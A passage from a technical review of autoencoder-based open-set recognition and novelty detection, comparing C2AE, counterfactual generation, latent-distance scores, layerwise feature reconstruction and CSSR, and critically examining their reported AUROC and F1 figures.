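Later figures for C2AE are much lower. *Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a method based on distances between class scores, lists C2AE at 0.711 on CIFAR-10. The table compares both sets of figures with those for Neal and colleagues' generated-image method.

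| Test | Neal and colleagues | C2AE, original paper | C2AE, 2021 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.988 | 0.989 | not listed |
| SVHN | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.699 | 0.895 | 0.711 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.838 | 0.955 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.827 | 0.937 | 0.803 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.586 | 0.748 | 0.581 |

On the lower figures, C2AE scores below Neal and colleagues' method on every listed test except CIFAR-10. It also scores within 0.01 of a plain softmax threshold on every test except CIFAR-10, where it leads by 0.034.

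The two AUROC figures for C2AE on CIFAR-10 differ by 0.184. A lucky choice of classes probably doesn't explain this, since Neal and colleagues' AUROC varied by 0.038 between class splits. Oza and Patel ran only their own method and copied the other scores from Neal and colleagues, so any difference in set-up would have affected C2AE alone. The original figure is also high compared with later work, as the two strongest methods in Miller and colleagues' comparison reached only 0.807 and 0.801 on CIFAR-10.

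The lower figure is also questionable. Miller and colleagues do not explain whether they reran C2AE or took its scores from elsewhere. They also report a spread of only 0.008 for C2AE on CIFAR-10, while every other method with a score on that test has a spread of at least 0.030. C2AE may therefore have been measured on different class splits, or over repeated runs on one split. Rerunning every method with published code on the same splits would settle the matter.

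Other comparisons still use the original scores. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* copies the published AUROCs for C2AE and its rivals, since most of the methods had no released code. It explains why C2AE does so well, but the actual gain may be much smaller than those scores suggest. Until someone accounts for the difference, the 0.895 is poor evidence that reconstruction error detects new object classes.

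### Acoustic scenes

A test on sound gives some independent support for an altered version of C2AE. In *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification*, Kwiatkowska, Kalinowski and colleagues (2020) wanted to recognise where a ten-second recording was made, such as an office or the metro. They had ten known scenes and converted each recording into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how loud each frequency band is at each moment.

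Their "Adapted C2AE" tries only the label that the classifier predicts, so it needs one decoder pass regardless of the number of classes. This can change the decision. If the classifier mistakes the 1 from the earlier example for a 2, the original rule accepts the image as a 2 because the error under the label "1" is only 0.08. The adapted rule uses only the error under the label "2", which is 0.21, and rejects the image. Kwiatkowska and colleagues regard both answers as equally wrong, but an operator who sends rejected inputs to a person would prefer the rejection, though it lowers the AUROC, which counts every rejected known as a mistake.

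They also changed the decoder's target for a wrong label from a random recording of another class to silence, represented by zeros, because they expected a constant target to make training more stable. But they had already standardised each frequency band to have an average of zero, so a grid of zeros would be the average recording, not a silent one. A recording close to average would then have a small error under any label.

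The other changes were smaller. They trained the autoencoder separately from the classifier so the method would work with any classifier. They weighted the losses 0.8 and 0.2, and set the threshold by hand at 0.3 because they judged from the LFW ablation that calculating it automatically, as C2AE does, helped little.

Adapted C2AE reached an AUROC of 0.855, against 0.711 for OpenMax and 0.687 for a softmax threshold. At its chosen threshold, it correctly identified 60.2% of the known recordings and rejected 70.4% of the unknown ones. Without rejection, the classifier identified 71.5% of the known recordings. A softmax threshold of 0.7 rejected slightly more unknown recordings (76.2%) but identified only 45.8% of the known ones.

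Kwiatkowska and colleagues also tried giving the classifier real examples of unknown scenes as an extra class, and to their surprise this hardly helped. The average of known and unknown accuracy rose from 65.3% to 66.0% for the adapted C2AE, and the softmax threshold of 0.7 did worse with the extra class than without it. Label-conditioned reconstruction was more useful here than a limited set of real unknowns.

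The size of the networks may account for part of the gain. The softmax and OpenMax scores depended entirely on the classifier, which was deliberately small, with 70,000 parameters, while the autoencoder had about 1.4 million. The autoencoder's encoder could also keep details that the classifier discards, unlike the frozen encoder in the original C2AE.

### Comparing an image with versions of itself

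C2AE's code comes from an encoder trained to classify, so it contains a lot of information about the class, which a wrong label has to override. *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a code z(x) that is meant to describe everything about an image except its class, such as the viewpoint or the colours, and leaves the label to supply the class. The generator can then show what the image would look like if it belonged to each known class, for example if it were a 2.

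If the image really is a 2, the version generated under the label "2" should be the image itself. Yue and colleagues call this the consistency rule. To test an image, they generate one version under each known label and measure the distance to the nearest:

d_min = min over y of ‖x − G(z(x), y)‖₂

Yue and colleagues reject the image if d_min exceeds a threshold. Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, point out that this test resembles C2AE's. It also needs one pass per known class, as C2AE's does, but the two methods' codes carry different information. C2AE might struggle to rebuild a house number in unusual colours, because colour doesn't help to classify digits. Yue and colleagues show generated house numbers that keep the colours of both the digit and its background, so their method should be less likely to reject a known digit because it looks unusual.

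Three losses push the model towards this division. A variational autoencoder loss rewards good reconstruction and penalises codes that stray from a standard normal distribution, with extra weight on the penalty. Storing information in the code raises this penalty, and because the label already supplies the class, the model can reduce the penalty by leaving the class out of the code. A contrastive loss makes the reconstruction under the right label closer to the original image than those under wrong labels, so the generator cannot ignore the label. The third is a GAN loss, whose discriminator checks whether each generated image looks real for its label.

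Yue and colleagues call a generated image "faithful" if it lies among the images that real classes, known or unknown, could produce. They prove that generation is faithful exactly when the code and the label are disentangled, meaning that each can change without affecting the other. Distances between an image and its generated versions are informative only if both belong to the same space of real images.

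The consistency rule justifies rejecting images but not accepting them. It guarantees that a 2 matches its version under the label "2", so an image that matches none of its versions belongs to no known class. When the system accepts an image, however, it assumes that an image matching one of its versions belongs to that class, which the rule does not guarantee. This assumption could fail for an unknown 7. Because the model never saw a 7 in training, it was not trained to leave "7-ness" out of the code z. If z encodes the bar and the slanted stroke as style, the version under the label "1" may look like the 7.

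In their class-split tests, Yue and colleagues report macro-averaged F1 over five splits. On MNIST their method scored 91.4%, CGDL 89.0% and OpenMax 85.9%. On CIFAR-10 the scores were closer, at 72.6%, 71.0% and 71.4% in the same order. The largest gain over CGDL was on CIFAR+50, from 71.0% to 74.6%. F1 varied widely between splits, but their method scored highest in each one. They used CGDL to classify the accepted images, and its accuracy on known classes was similar to a standard network's, so the gain comes from better rejection.

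The theory fits the digits better than the photographs. Yue and colleagues concede that the images generated for CIFAR-10 do not look sensible, although distances to them still help separate known from unknown classes. They had to train a classifier and map the regions it responded to in order to show that the images contain anything meaningful. If the generated photographs look like nothing real, they are hard to call faithful, and the improvement of one or two points must come from something else.

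Their comparison omits C2AE, so the experiments don't establish whether separating class from appearance improves on C2AE's simpler training with wrong labels. Sun and Dong mention a similar counterfactual method for radar images of targets that also outperformed other open-set methods.

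## Why can an autoencoder reconstruct a class it has never seen?

C2AE trains its decoder to reconstruct images poorly when given the wrong label, but most autoencoders used as novelty detectors learn only to reconstruct known images. Their loss does not penalize them for reconstructing other images just as well. Their reconstruction error can therefore reveal an unknown class only if their ability to reconstruct known images does not carry over to that class.

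An autoencoder can often reconstruct a class it has never seen because it learns regularities, such as smooth areas and pen strokes, that many classes share. A wide code lets the network copy almost any image, so unknown images also get small errors, while a narrow code loses details of the known images too, so their errors rise towards those of unknown images. The best size is somewhere in between, but a developer has no unknown images to find it with.

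### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image is a row of four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and images of the known class are bright on the left and dark on the right. A linear autoencoder, which computes only weighted sums, reduces each image to a code of two numbers, the mean of the left half and the mean of the right half. The decoder copies each mean into both pixels of the corresponding half.

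| Image | Class | Rebuilt image | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0) | Known | (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.04 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0), the same image at half brightness | Known | (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.01 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), flat grey | Unknown | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0), stripes | Unknown | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

A threshold on the error can reject the stripes, but no threshold can reject the grey image while accepting the known images. The error increases with how much the brightness changes within each half of an image, whatever its class. Dimming the known image cuts its error to a quarter.

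Changing the code size does not help with the grey image. With four numbers in the code, all the errors could be 0. With only one number, the overall mean, the error of the first known image would rise to 0.68, while the error of the grey image would still be 0.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder with a bottleneck perfectly reconstructs some images far from its training data. Such an autoencoder keeps the d directions in which the training images vary most. If these directions are the columns of a matrix V, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the autoencoder reconstructs an image x as xVVᵀ. Take any combination of the directions, a = cVᵀ. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix, aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a, so the error is zero for every c. Making c larger moves a as far from the training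 data as one likes. In the example, the images with zero error are those of the form (p, p, q, q).

Many nonlinear autoencoders use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into 0. Bouman and Heskes argue that beyond the edge of the training data no further units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one there. On two-dimensional artificial data, they found areas of almost perfect reconstruction far outside the training points and between two clusters of them.

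They then trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on the digits 4, 5 and 7, decoded points from across that space and measured the reconstruction error on the resulting images. One image shared features with the digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. When the training digits were 0 and 1, a mixture of the two had an error of 0.022, while every training image had an error of at least 1.61.

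Bouman and Heskes had to search for these images, and an image that the decoder produced is likely to be easy to reconstruct. The experiment shows that blind spots exist, but not that ordinary unknown classes fall into them. Whether a blind spot appeared also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and could change from one pass through the training data to the next. A developer who has only images of known classes cannot tell from their reconstruction errors whether a network has a blind spot, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for them before relying on the detector.

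### How wide should the code be?

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the effect of code size. They trained each autoencoder on a single MNIST digit, treated the other nine as unknown and tried ten code sizes from 2 to 798. The table gives the AUROC of the reconstruction error for three of the known digits.

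| Numbers in the code | Trained on 0 | Trained on 1 | Trained on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.810 |
| 32 | 0.957 | 0.998 | 0.738 |
| 128 | 0.854 | 0.999 | 0.715 |
| 798 | 0.905 | 0.998 | 0.652 |

The dilemma shows up for 0 and 2, where very small and very large codes both do worse than the best size. For 1, code size makes no difference, probably because a 1 is a single stroke, so every other digit contains shapes that the network was never trained to draw. A 2 has a curve, a diagonal and a bar, which also occur in other digits. The hardest digit was 8, with an AUROC of 0.778 at its best code size.

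According to the layer sizes that Denouden and colleagues list, their encoder shrinks every image to 98 numbers before the code layer. A code of 798 numbers can therefore carry no more information than one of 98, so the experiment does not test what happens when the bottleneck disappears.

*Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (Yong and Brintrup, 2022) removed the bottleneck by enlarging the code to as much as twice the size of the input for images and ten times for sensor readings and tabular data. Some versions also had skip connections, which let information bypass the code. If a wide code let the network copy everything, the AUROC should have dropped to about 0.5. With CIFAR photographs as the known data and SVHN house numbers as the unknowns, an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.686 with a code smaller than the input and 0.692 with a larger one. Skip connections raised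 the small code's score to 0.816. With pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) as the known data and MNIST digits as the unknowns, the small code scored 0.986 and the large one 0.976, and skip connections lowered the small code's score to 0.912.

Yong and Brintrup conclude that a network with a wide code does not necessarily learn to copy every input. They suggest that its nonlinear layers and the way it trains make exact copying hard to learn. However, their smallest code for CIFAR was still a tenth of the input, or about 300 numbers, so those experiments compared only wide codes. The choice of datasets also affected their results more than the size of the code did.

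Code size also affects what an autoencoder outputs for unfamiliar inputs. In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022) trained 19 autoencoders on MNIST that differed only in code size, and fed them ten datasets of random pixels. Networks with small codes turned the noise into digits. Networks with larger codes, still at most 19 numbers, turned it into what Agarwala and colleagues call "generalized characters", which look like writing but are not digits. These characters varied with the code size and the random starting weights.

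The reconstruction error stayed small only for MNIST, so it would probably have distinguished the noise from the digits at every code size, although Agarwala and colleagues didn't test detection. But a decoder that can draw characters outside its training set is more likely to reconstruct an unseen digit. Noise is a poor test of this because it lacks the strokes that an unseen digit shares with the known ones.

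### Zhou's two preconditions

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sets out when reconstruction error is a valid measure of novelty. It requires two things:

1. The input's code must lie in the region that the codes of known images occupy.
2. The decoder must be able to turn any code in that region back into a known image accurately.

If both conditions hold, an unknown image gets a large error, because the decoder turns its code into a known image, which differs from the input. If the code lies outside the region, the decoder may rebuild the unknown image well. Zhou gives the example of an entirely black image, which an autoencoder whose layers add no constants rebuilds perfectly because it turns zeros into zeros.

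Reconstruction error therefore has to be combined with a check on the code. Zhou writes this as

P(x is known) = F(distance between x and D(E(x))) · P(E(x) lies in the known region)

where E is the encoder, D is the decoder and F is a function that falls as the distance grows. The four-pixel autoencoder meets neither precondition. The code of the grey image is (0.5, 0.5), while known images have a much higher left mean than right mean. The decoder also cannot rebuild the known image (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0) exactly.

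Denouden and colleagues found the same problem with codes in real autoencoders. When they trained a network with a 16-number code on 0s, it reconstructed some images of other digits with lower error than at least 48% of the 0s in the test set. They explain that such images lie close to the surface that the decoder can draw, but far from the part of it that contains the training images.

Their remedy is to add the distance in the latent code to the reconstruction error ℓ:

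novelty(x) = α · D_M(E(x)) + β · ℓ(x, D(E(x)))

D_M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a code z lies from the average training code μ, relative to how much the training codes vary:

D_M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training codes, which describes how much the codes vary in each direction. If they typically vary by 2 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 counts as a distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 10 in the second. The weights α and β put the two scores on the same scale, and Denouden and colleagues set them using known images only.

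At the code size where reconstruction error worked best, the combined score had a higher AUROC for eight of the ten digits. The average rose only from 0.917 to 0.928, partly because the AUROC for the digit 5 fell from 0.920 to 0.802. The gain was larger at code sizes where reconstruction error worked less well. For the digit 2, the AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.937 with a code of 64 numbers, but fell from 0.652 to 0.599 with the widest code, which had 798. Each network had only one known class. With several, the average code may lie between the classes, where no known image has its code, and Bouman and Heskes warn that unknown images can have codes in such places.

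The requirement on the decoder is harder to meet for photographs than for digits. To rebuild one accurately, the code must hold many details unrelated to the photograph's class, which takes a large latent space. Zhou argues that a large latent space makes it harder to tell whether a code lies in the known region, and therefore prefers to rebuild the features of a trained classifier instead of pixels.

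### Smoothness, complexity and contrast

Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection Via Blurring*, tested whether smoothing an image improves its score when its class stays the same. They trained a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder whose code consists of entries from a learned table, on CIFAR-10. To blur a test image, they split each colour channel into a sum of simple patterns and removed the 28 weakest. The VQ-VAE had a lower loss on the blurred copies than on the originals. Blurring did not change the class of an image, and the network had never trained on blurred images, so neither a change of class nor familiarity with blurred images can explain the lower loss.

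They also tested GPND, a detector that scores an image by its position relative to the latent surface of an autoencoder. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the known images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, GPND rejected 76.7% of LSUN scenes. With LSUN as the known data, it rejected only 5.9% of CIFAR-10 images, close to the 5% of known images that the threshold rejects. If the score measured how much two datasets differ, swapping them should not have caused such a large drop.

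GPND also failed on house numbers from SVHN, rejecting only 5.0% of them when trained on CIFAR-10. Choi and Chung link this failure to images that a few simple patterns can largely describe. They then trained a detector that does not reconstruct images, teaching it to tell photographs from their blurred copies. Its rejection rate for house numbers rose from 0.8% to 96.9%. This supports their explanation, although they used examples from the unknown datasets to choose the amount of blurring.

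Zhou found a similar pattern. A pixel autoencoder with an added model of its code, trained on CIFAR-100, had an AUROC of 0.933 on shrunken LSUN scenes but only 0.700 on patches cropped from LSUN photographs. This is consistent with the known differences between the two sets of images, since the cropped patches are often plain and the shrunken images contain artificial noise. However, the AUROC was almost the same for the two versions of TinyImageNet (0.892 cropped and 0.894 shrunken), so image preparation does not always matter.

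*AEROBLADE* (2024) measured how reconstruction error varies with complexity within single images. It used the autoencoders of latent diffusion models, which generate images in a compressed latent space, to distinguish real images from generated ones. In real images, patches that compressed to larger JPEG files, a rough measure of complexity, had larger reconstruction errors, and areas of a single colour had the smallest. The autoencoders reconstructed complex patches much better in generated images, so complexity was not the only influence. These autoencoders were not built to detect new classes, but the result suggests why a new class with plain backgrounds can be mistaken for a known one.

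Contrast matters for a mathematical reason. Zhou shows that an autoencoder f made of ReLU layers acts as a linear function Γx + B within each small region of its input space, which gives

‖x − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ · ‖x‖ + ‖B‖

Here I is the identity matrix and ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, which is small for an image with mostly dark pixels. The inequality sets only an upper limit on the error, but the limit shrinks as the image gets fainter. Zhou derived it for feature vectors, and it applies equally to pixels. It explains why dimming the known image in the four-pixel example reduced its error.

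Known classes also differ in how hard they are to reconstruct. *ARES* (2022) found that training images of one class had much lower errors than those of most other classes. If the developer sets one threshold for all classes, an unknown image that resembles this class can have several times the class's usual error and still be accepted as known. *ARES* therefore compares an image's error with the errors of the training images that have the most similar codes.

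### New digits in the same handwriting

In these experiments, either the class stays the same or the class and the style change together. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, changed only the class. They first repeated an earlier experiment in which a pixel autoencoder trained on MNIST digits classified letters in unusual typefaces as novel. The letters came from the notMNIST dataset, so they differed from the digits in style as well as class.

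Rausch and colleagues then trained the same kind of autoencoder on seven digits, leaving out 2, 3 and 5. The code had 50 numbers, and the threshold was set so that 99% of the training images had a lower error. The autoencoder still rejected the letters, but it accepted 83% of the unseen digits. A classifier trained on the same seven digits, which rejected an image if no class had a probability above 99%, accepted 14 of 100 unseen digits and 69 of 100 letters. The autoencoder responded mainly to the change of style, while the classifier responded mainly to the change of class.

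Denouden and colleagues' autoencoders detected unseen digits much better, but each was trained on only one digit. Seven digits together contain most of the strokes in the other three, so an autoencoder trained on all seven probably learns to reconstruct handwriting in general. Reconstruction error is therefore less promising for a classifier with many known classes than the single-class results suggest.

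Rausch and colleagues narrowed the code to seven numbers, one for each known class. This helped, but the autoencoder still missed more unseen digits than the classifier did. After they also changed the number and width of the other layers, it missed only 8%. They found this layout by experimenting on the same task, so that figure may be optimistic. The autoencoder also rejected 8% of the known digits, although the threshold should have rejected about 1%, which suggests that the network rebuilt its training images better than new images of the same digits.

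The final version compares class labels instead of measuring pixel error. It runs the classifier on both the original image and its reconstruction, and rejects the image if the labels differ. This caught all 100 unseen digits and all 100 letters, but it also rejected 20 of the 100 known digits. Like C2AE, it uses reconstruction to check whether an image fits a class.

### Where pixel error works

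*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the usual argument for reconstruction error. To rebuild its training data from a small code, a model must learn the patterns and dependencies in that data, so it should reconstruct inputs that lack them poorly. This argument has mathematical support in some cases. *ZigZag* (2022), which estimates a network's uncertainty by a related method, cites results that connect the error of a denoising autoencoder (one trained to remove added noise) with the log-probability of the data.

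Reconstruction error, however, is related to the slope of the log-probability, not its height. When the added noise is small, the difference between the rebuilt input and the original points in the direction where the probability density rises fastest. The slope is zero at a peak, where typical known images lie, but also at the bottom of a valley between two clusters. A small error in such a valley is therefore consistent with the theory, even though few known images lie there. Knowing the density itself would not reliably identify unknown images either, because generative models can assign higher likelihoods to unknown images than to known ones.

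Pixel error works best when the normal inputs are nearly alike. In *Proximally Sensitive Error for Anomaly Detection and Feature Learning* (2022), a model trained on images of an intact product, such as a capsule, cannot reconstruct a crushed part, so the difference between the input and its reconstruction shows where the damage is. The model is principal component analysis, a linear method with the blind spots that Bouman and Heskes describe, but a crushed capsule does not fall into one. The developer can also use examples of damaged products to choose the number of components, which removes much of the bottleneck dilemma, though open-set recognition has no such examples.

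Comparing each pixel's reconstruction error with its usual error on the training set also helps, because regions that are always hard to reconstruct then don't cause false alarms. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025) does this to find faults in the interior sounds of electric vehicles. Its model learns to reconstruct spectrograms of healthy sounds, and the detector flags a pixel only if its error is far above normal for that pixel. The detector missed one fault, modulation, whose error map looked no different from that of a healthy sound.

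Yong and Brintrup also got fairly good results on industrial sensor data. An ordinary autoencoder with a bottleneck had an average AUROC of 0.879 for detecting wear in a hydraulic test rig and 0.817 for detecting defective forged parts. In all these uses, the operator wants to find unusual patterns in the signal, whereas an open-set classifier also has to accept unusual images of its known classes.

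## Does reconstructing learned features work better than reconstructing pixels?

A pixel autoencoder can reconstruct a known digit poorly just because its background is unfamiliar. Reconstructing a trained classifier's internal features could avoid this. If the classifier has learned to ignore background texture, a 3 on brick has nearly the same features as a 3 on paper, so their reconstruction errors should be similar.

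In experiments, reconstructing features worked much better than reconstructing pixels once researchers corrected for the size of the feature vectors. However, most of the gain seems to come from features that already separate known classes from unknown ones. In the most direct comparison, feature reconstruction error was slightly worse at detecting unknown classes than an ordinary classifier's confidence.

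The approach also risks missing new classes, because a classifier may discard the details that would identify them. Suppose the known classes are cars, ships and aeroplanes, and the classifier recognises cars by their wheels alone. A truck also has wheels, and if its features match those of a car, no score computed from the features can distinguish the two. A pixel autoencoder would at least have the truck's shape in its input.

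### Layerwise semantic reconstruction

Zhou's method, layerwise semantic reconstruction, rebuilds the features in the layer just before a classifier's class scores. It tries to meet both of his preconditions for a valid reconstruction error. A very small code makes outlying codes easier to detect but known inputs harder to rebuild. Zhou therefore compresses the features in two steps, each with its own decoder, which has to restore only what that step removed.

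1. A linear layer W turns the features v into one score per known class. The first decoder rebuilds v from these scores.
2. Softmax turns the scores, divided by 100, into probabilities. The second decoder rebuilds the divided scores from the probabilities.

The original classifier stays frozen. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors and a classification loss that pushes the class probabilities of known images towards certainty. The final code is therefore a list of class probabilities, and a low maximum suggests that the code lies outside the known region.

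Softmax discards only the overall level of the scores, so the second decoder has to fill in the level that is usual for known images. Suppose an unknown 7 has scores of −5, 1, −1, −3, −3 and −5. Its probabilities are the same as those of a known digit with scores of −1, 5, 3, 1, 1 and −1. If the decoder returns the known digit's scores, it is wrong by 4 on every class, and this error reflects the weak evidence that is lost in the softmax probabilities.

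Zhou also had to change how he measured the error. Classifiers tend to produce smaller features for unfamiliar images, and small vectors are easier to rebuild. He divides the error by the length of the original vector:

NL2(f, f̃) = ‖f − f̃‖ / ‖f‖

Here f is the original vector and f̃ is the rebuilt one. Suppose a known image has features of length 5 and an error of 1, while an unknown image has features of length 1 and an error of 0.6. The plain error makes the unknown image look more familiar. Dividing each error by the feature length gives 0.2 for the known image and 0.6 for the unknown one, so the unknown image correctly has the larger error.

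The final score is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1. One compares the highest probability with those of held-out known images, and the other two do the same for the two reconstruction errors. Zhou fits a Gaussian distribution to each quantity using known images alone, so the method needs no examples of unknowns.

He tested each change with CIFAR-100 as the known data and a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a strong convolutional network, as the classifier. The table gives AUROCs, and the last column shows the average of his results on five outlier sets.

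| Version | LSUN, cropped | LSUN, resized | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, plain error | 0.700 | 0.933 | 0.863 |
| Features, plain error | 0.075 | 0.805 | 0.574 |
| Features, normalised error | 0.981 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| Code also trained with the classification loss | 0.987 | 0.960 | 0.972 |
| Complete method | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.986 |

Reconstructing features instead of pixels made detection much worse until Zhou normalised the error. Before normalisation, the AUROC was 0.075, meaning that nearly all the cropped scenes had smaller errors than the known images. With normalisation, features did far better than pixels, and the two-step design improved detection slightly more.

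However, the experiment does not separate the effect of reconstruction from the effect of feature quality. The pixel autoencoder did not use the trained classifier, while every later version did. Zhou also gives no result for the same classifier's softmax confidence, so it is unclear how much the decoders add beyond that baseline.

Zhou's DenseNet results suggest that the features matter a lot. The method works best when the classifier is very confident about known images, so he trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This lowered the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about one point, but the DenseNet's fell from 77% to 72%. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, the detector accepted 0.5% of resized LSUN scenes with the Wide-ResNet and 14.6% with the DenseNet. An earlier ensemble of five classifiers accepted 0.8% with the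 DenseNet.

Zhou's abstract reports an even lower rate of 0.2%, for cropped TinyImageNet images with CIFAR-100 as the known data. This figure comes from a version without the adjustment that stops known images from getting scores near zero, and Zhou lists that version's AUROC as 0.913. The two figures can't both be right, because a detector that accepts 95% of knowns and 0.2% of unknowns must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.998, or about 0.948. The complete method's figures, 1.5% and 0.994, are compatible and more useful.

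### One autoencoder for each class

Zhou adds a detector to a finished classifier. CSSR, which Huang, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition*, uses reconstruction error to do the classifying as well. The backbone, which is the main part of the network, turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region. Each known class i has its own small autoencoder A_i, which compresses a feature vector z to 64 numbers and rebuilds it. The error is the sum of the absolute differences:

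d_i(z) = ‖z − A_i(z)‖₁

The class whose autoencoder has the smallest error gets the highest probability:

p(i | z) = exp(−γ·d_i(z)) / Σⱼ exp(−γ·d_j(z))

The constant γ, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sharply the probabilities differ. The network averages these probabilities over all regions and picks the class with the highest average. The backbone and the autoencoders train together on the ordinary classification loss, so the backbone, unlike Zhou's frozen classifier, can change its features to suit the autoencoders.

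Training a separate autoencoder for each class addresses the blind spots between clusters of known images, because no autoencoder has to cover the gap between classes.

Huang and colleagues use absolute differences because squared distance can make a classifier more confident in a class as the input moves away from it. Suppose two classes each consist of a single point, at 0 and 1 on a line. At 0, the squared distances to the two points are 0 and 1, a difference of 1 in favour of the first class. At −1 they are 1 and 4, so the difference grows to 3 and the classifier becomes more confident even though the input is further from both classes. With absolute distances, the difference is 1 at both 0 and −1.

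Absolute distances remove the reward but do not make the classifier less confident at −1, so CSSR needs a separate score for rejection. If the errors for three known classes are 10, 30 and 40, the first class gets a probability of 84%. It would still get 84% if every error were 20 higher, even though none of the autoencoders would then fit the image well.

The rejection score uses the error of the predicted class c:

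s(z) = −d_c(z) / ‖z‖₁²

A higher score means a more familiar image. Dividing the error by the size of z once gives the relative error, which matters because unknown images tend to have weak features that are easy to rebuild. Dividing again favours images with strong features. Huang and colleagues combine this score with two others that don't use reconstruction error. One measures how strongly the image activates the features typical of its predicted class, and the other measures whether the same features are active together as in that class's training images. They put the three scores on a common scale, add them, and set the threshold to accept 95% of known images.

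On the usual class-split tests, CSSR had an AUROC of 0.913 on CIFAR-10 and 0.823 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.677 and 0.577 for a softmax threshold. But Huang and colleagues took the softmax figures from earlier papers, which used other networks and training. On ImageNet, with 100 known classes and 900 unknown, they trained an ordinary classifier themselves, and it scored 0.910, compared with a published 0.797 for softmax on a larger network. CSSR scored 0.937. Training the ordinary classifier better therefore raised AUROC about four times as much as adding CSSR did.

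To compare the scores directly, they used ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes, with 10 treated as known and 20 as unknown. They trained both models with a ResNet18 backbone. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | Ordinary classifier | CSSR |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.935 | not listed |
| Relative reconstruction error | not applicable | 0.913 |
| Size of the features | 0.393 | 0.915 |
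| Reconstruction error and size combined | not applicable | 0.948 |
| Features typical of the predicted class | 0.925 | 0.955 |
| Features active together | 0.871 | 0.946 |
| All three CSSR scores | not applicable | 0.953 |

CSSR's best single score didn't use reconstruction error. The size of the features was useless for detection in the ordinary classifier but worked well in CSSR, so training with class-specific autoencoders evidently changed the features. Reconstruction seems to help here mainly by training the backbone. But the experiment used only one choice of known classes, and some of the differences are too small to rely on.

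Another experiment gives better evidence that the autoencoders themselves help. Huang and colleagues froze a backbone pretrained on ImageNet and trained only the final layer, using iNaturalist photographs as unknowns. The ordinary final layer had an AUROC of 0.872 and CSSR had 0.938. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the share of unknowns rejected rose from 41% to 71%. Better features cannot explain this gain, because the backbone did not change. However, the unknowns came from a different dataset, so they may differ from the known images in style as well as class.

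CSSR's gains also depended on how researchers resized the outlier images. One version of CSSR averaged the features before classifying them, instead of classifying each region. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, this version beat an ordinary linear layer on the original outliers, which had a resizing fault (0.985 against 0.953 on LSUN), but did worse than the linear layer on outliers without the fault (0.897 against 0.923). The full version of CSSR did best on both, with 0.988 and 0.962.

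Feature reconstruction does not remove the influence of background. Among the unknown images that CSSR most confidently accepted as aircraft, sailboats were the most common. Huang and colleagues attribute this to similar backgrounds and textures, so the features evidently still contained some information about the sea or sky.

### Rejecting by position in the code

Some other methods still reconstruct pixels but reject images mainly by where their codes lie in the latent space. A variational autoencoder usually pulls all its codes towards one Gaussian cluster. *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* describes CGDL, which gives each known class its own cluster. A classifier predicts the class from the code, and a ladder of side connections passes information from the encoder's middle layers to the decoder.

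For a code z, CGDL calculates how well it fits class k. If m_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of the class's codes in coordinate j, and N_j is a standard normal variable, the published formula amounts to

P_k(z) = 1 − Πⱼ Pr(|N_j| < |z_j − m_j| / σ_j)

The image is unknown if P_k is below 0.5 for every class, or if its reconstruction error is above a threshold. Taken literally, the formula for P_k is very lenient. If a code matches the class mean exactly in one coordinate, the product is 0 and P_k is 1, however far away the other coordinates are. Even a code two standard deviations from the mean in all 32 of CGDL's coordinates would have a P_k of about 0.77. A Mahalanobis distance, which adds up the deviations, would be unusually large for both codes.

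The CGDL experiments used the same type of convolutional backbone as CROSR. On class-split tests, CGDL's F1 was 0.034 higher than CROSR's on MNIST and 0.013 lower on CIFAR-10. The MNIST difference is smaller than the variation between CGDL's runs (0.055). In the ablation on CIFAR-100, rejecting by the code helped a model with the ladder but made no visible difference to one without it. A code seems to be useful for rejection only if the network keeps enough information to build a good one.

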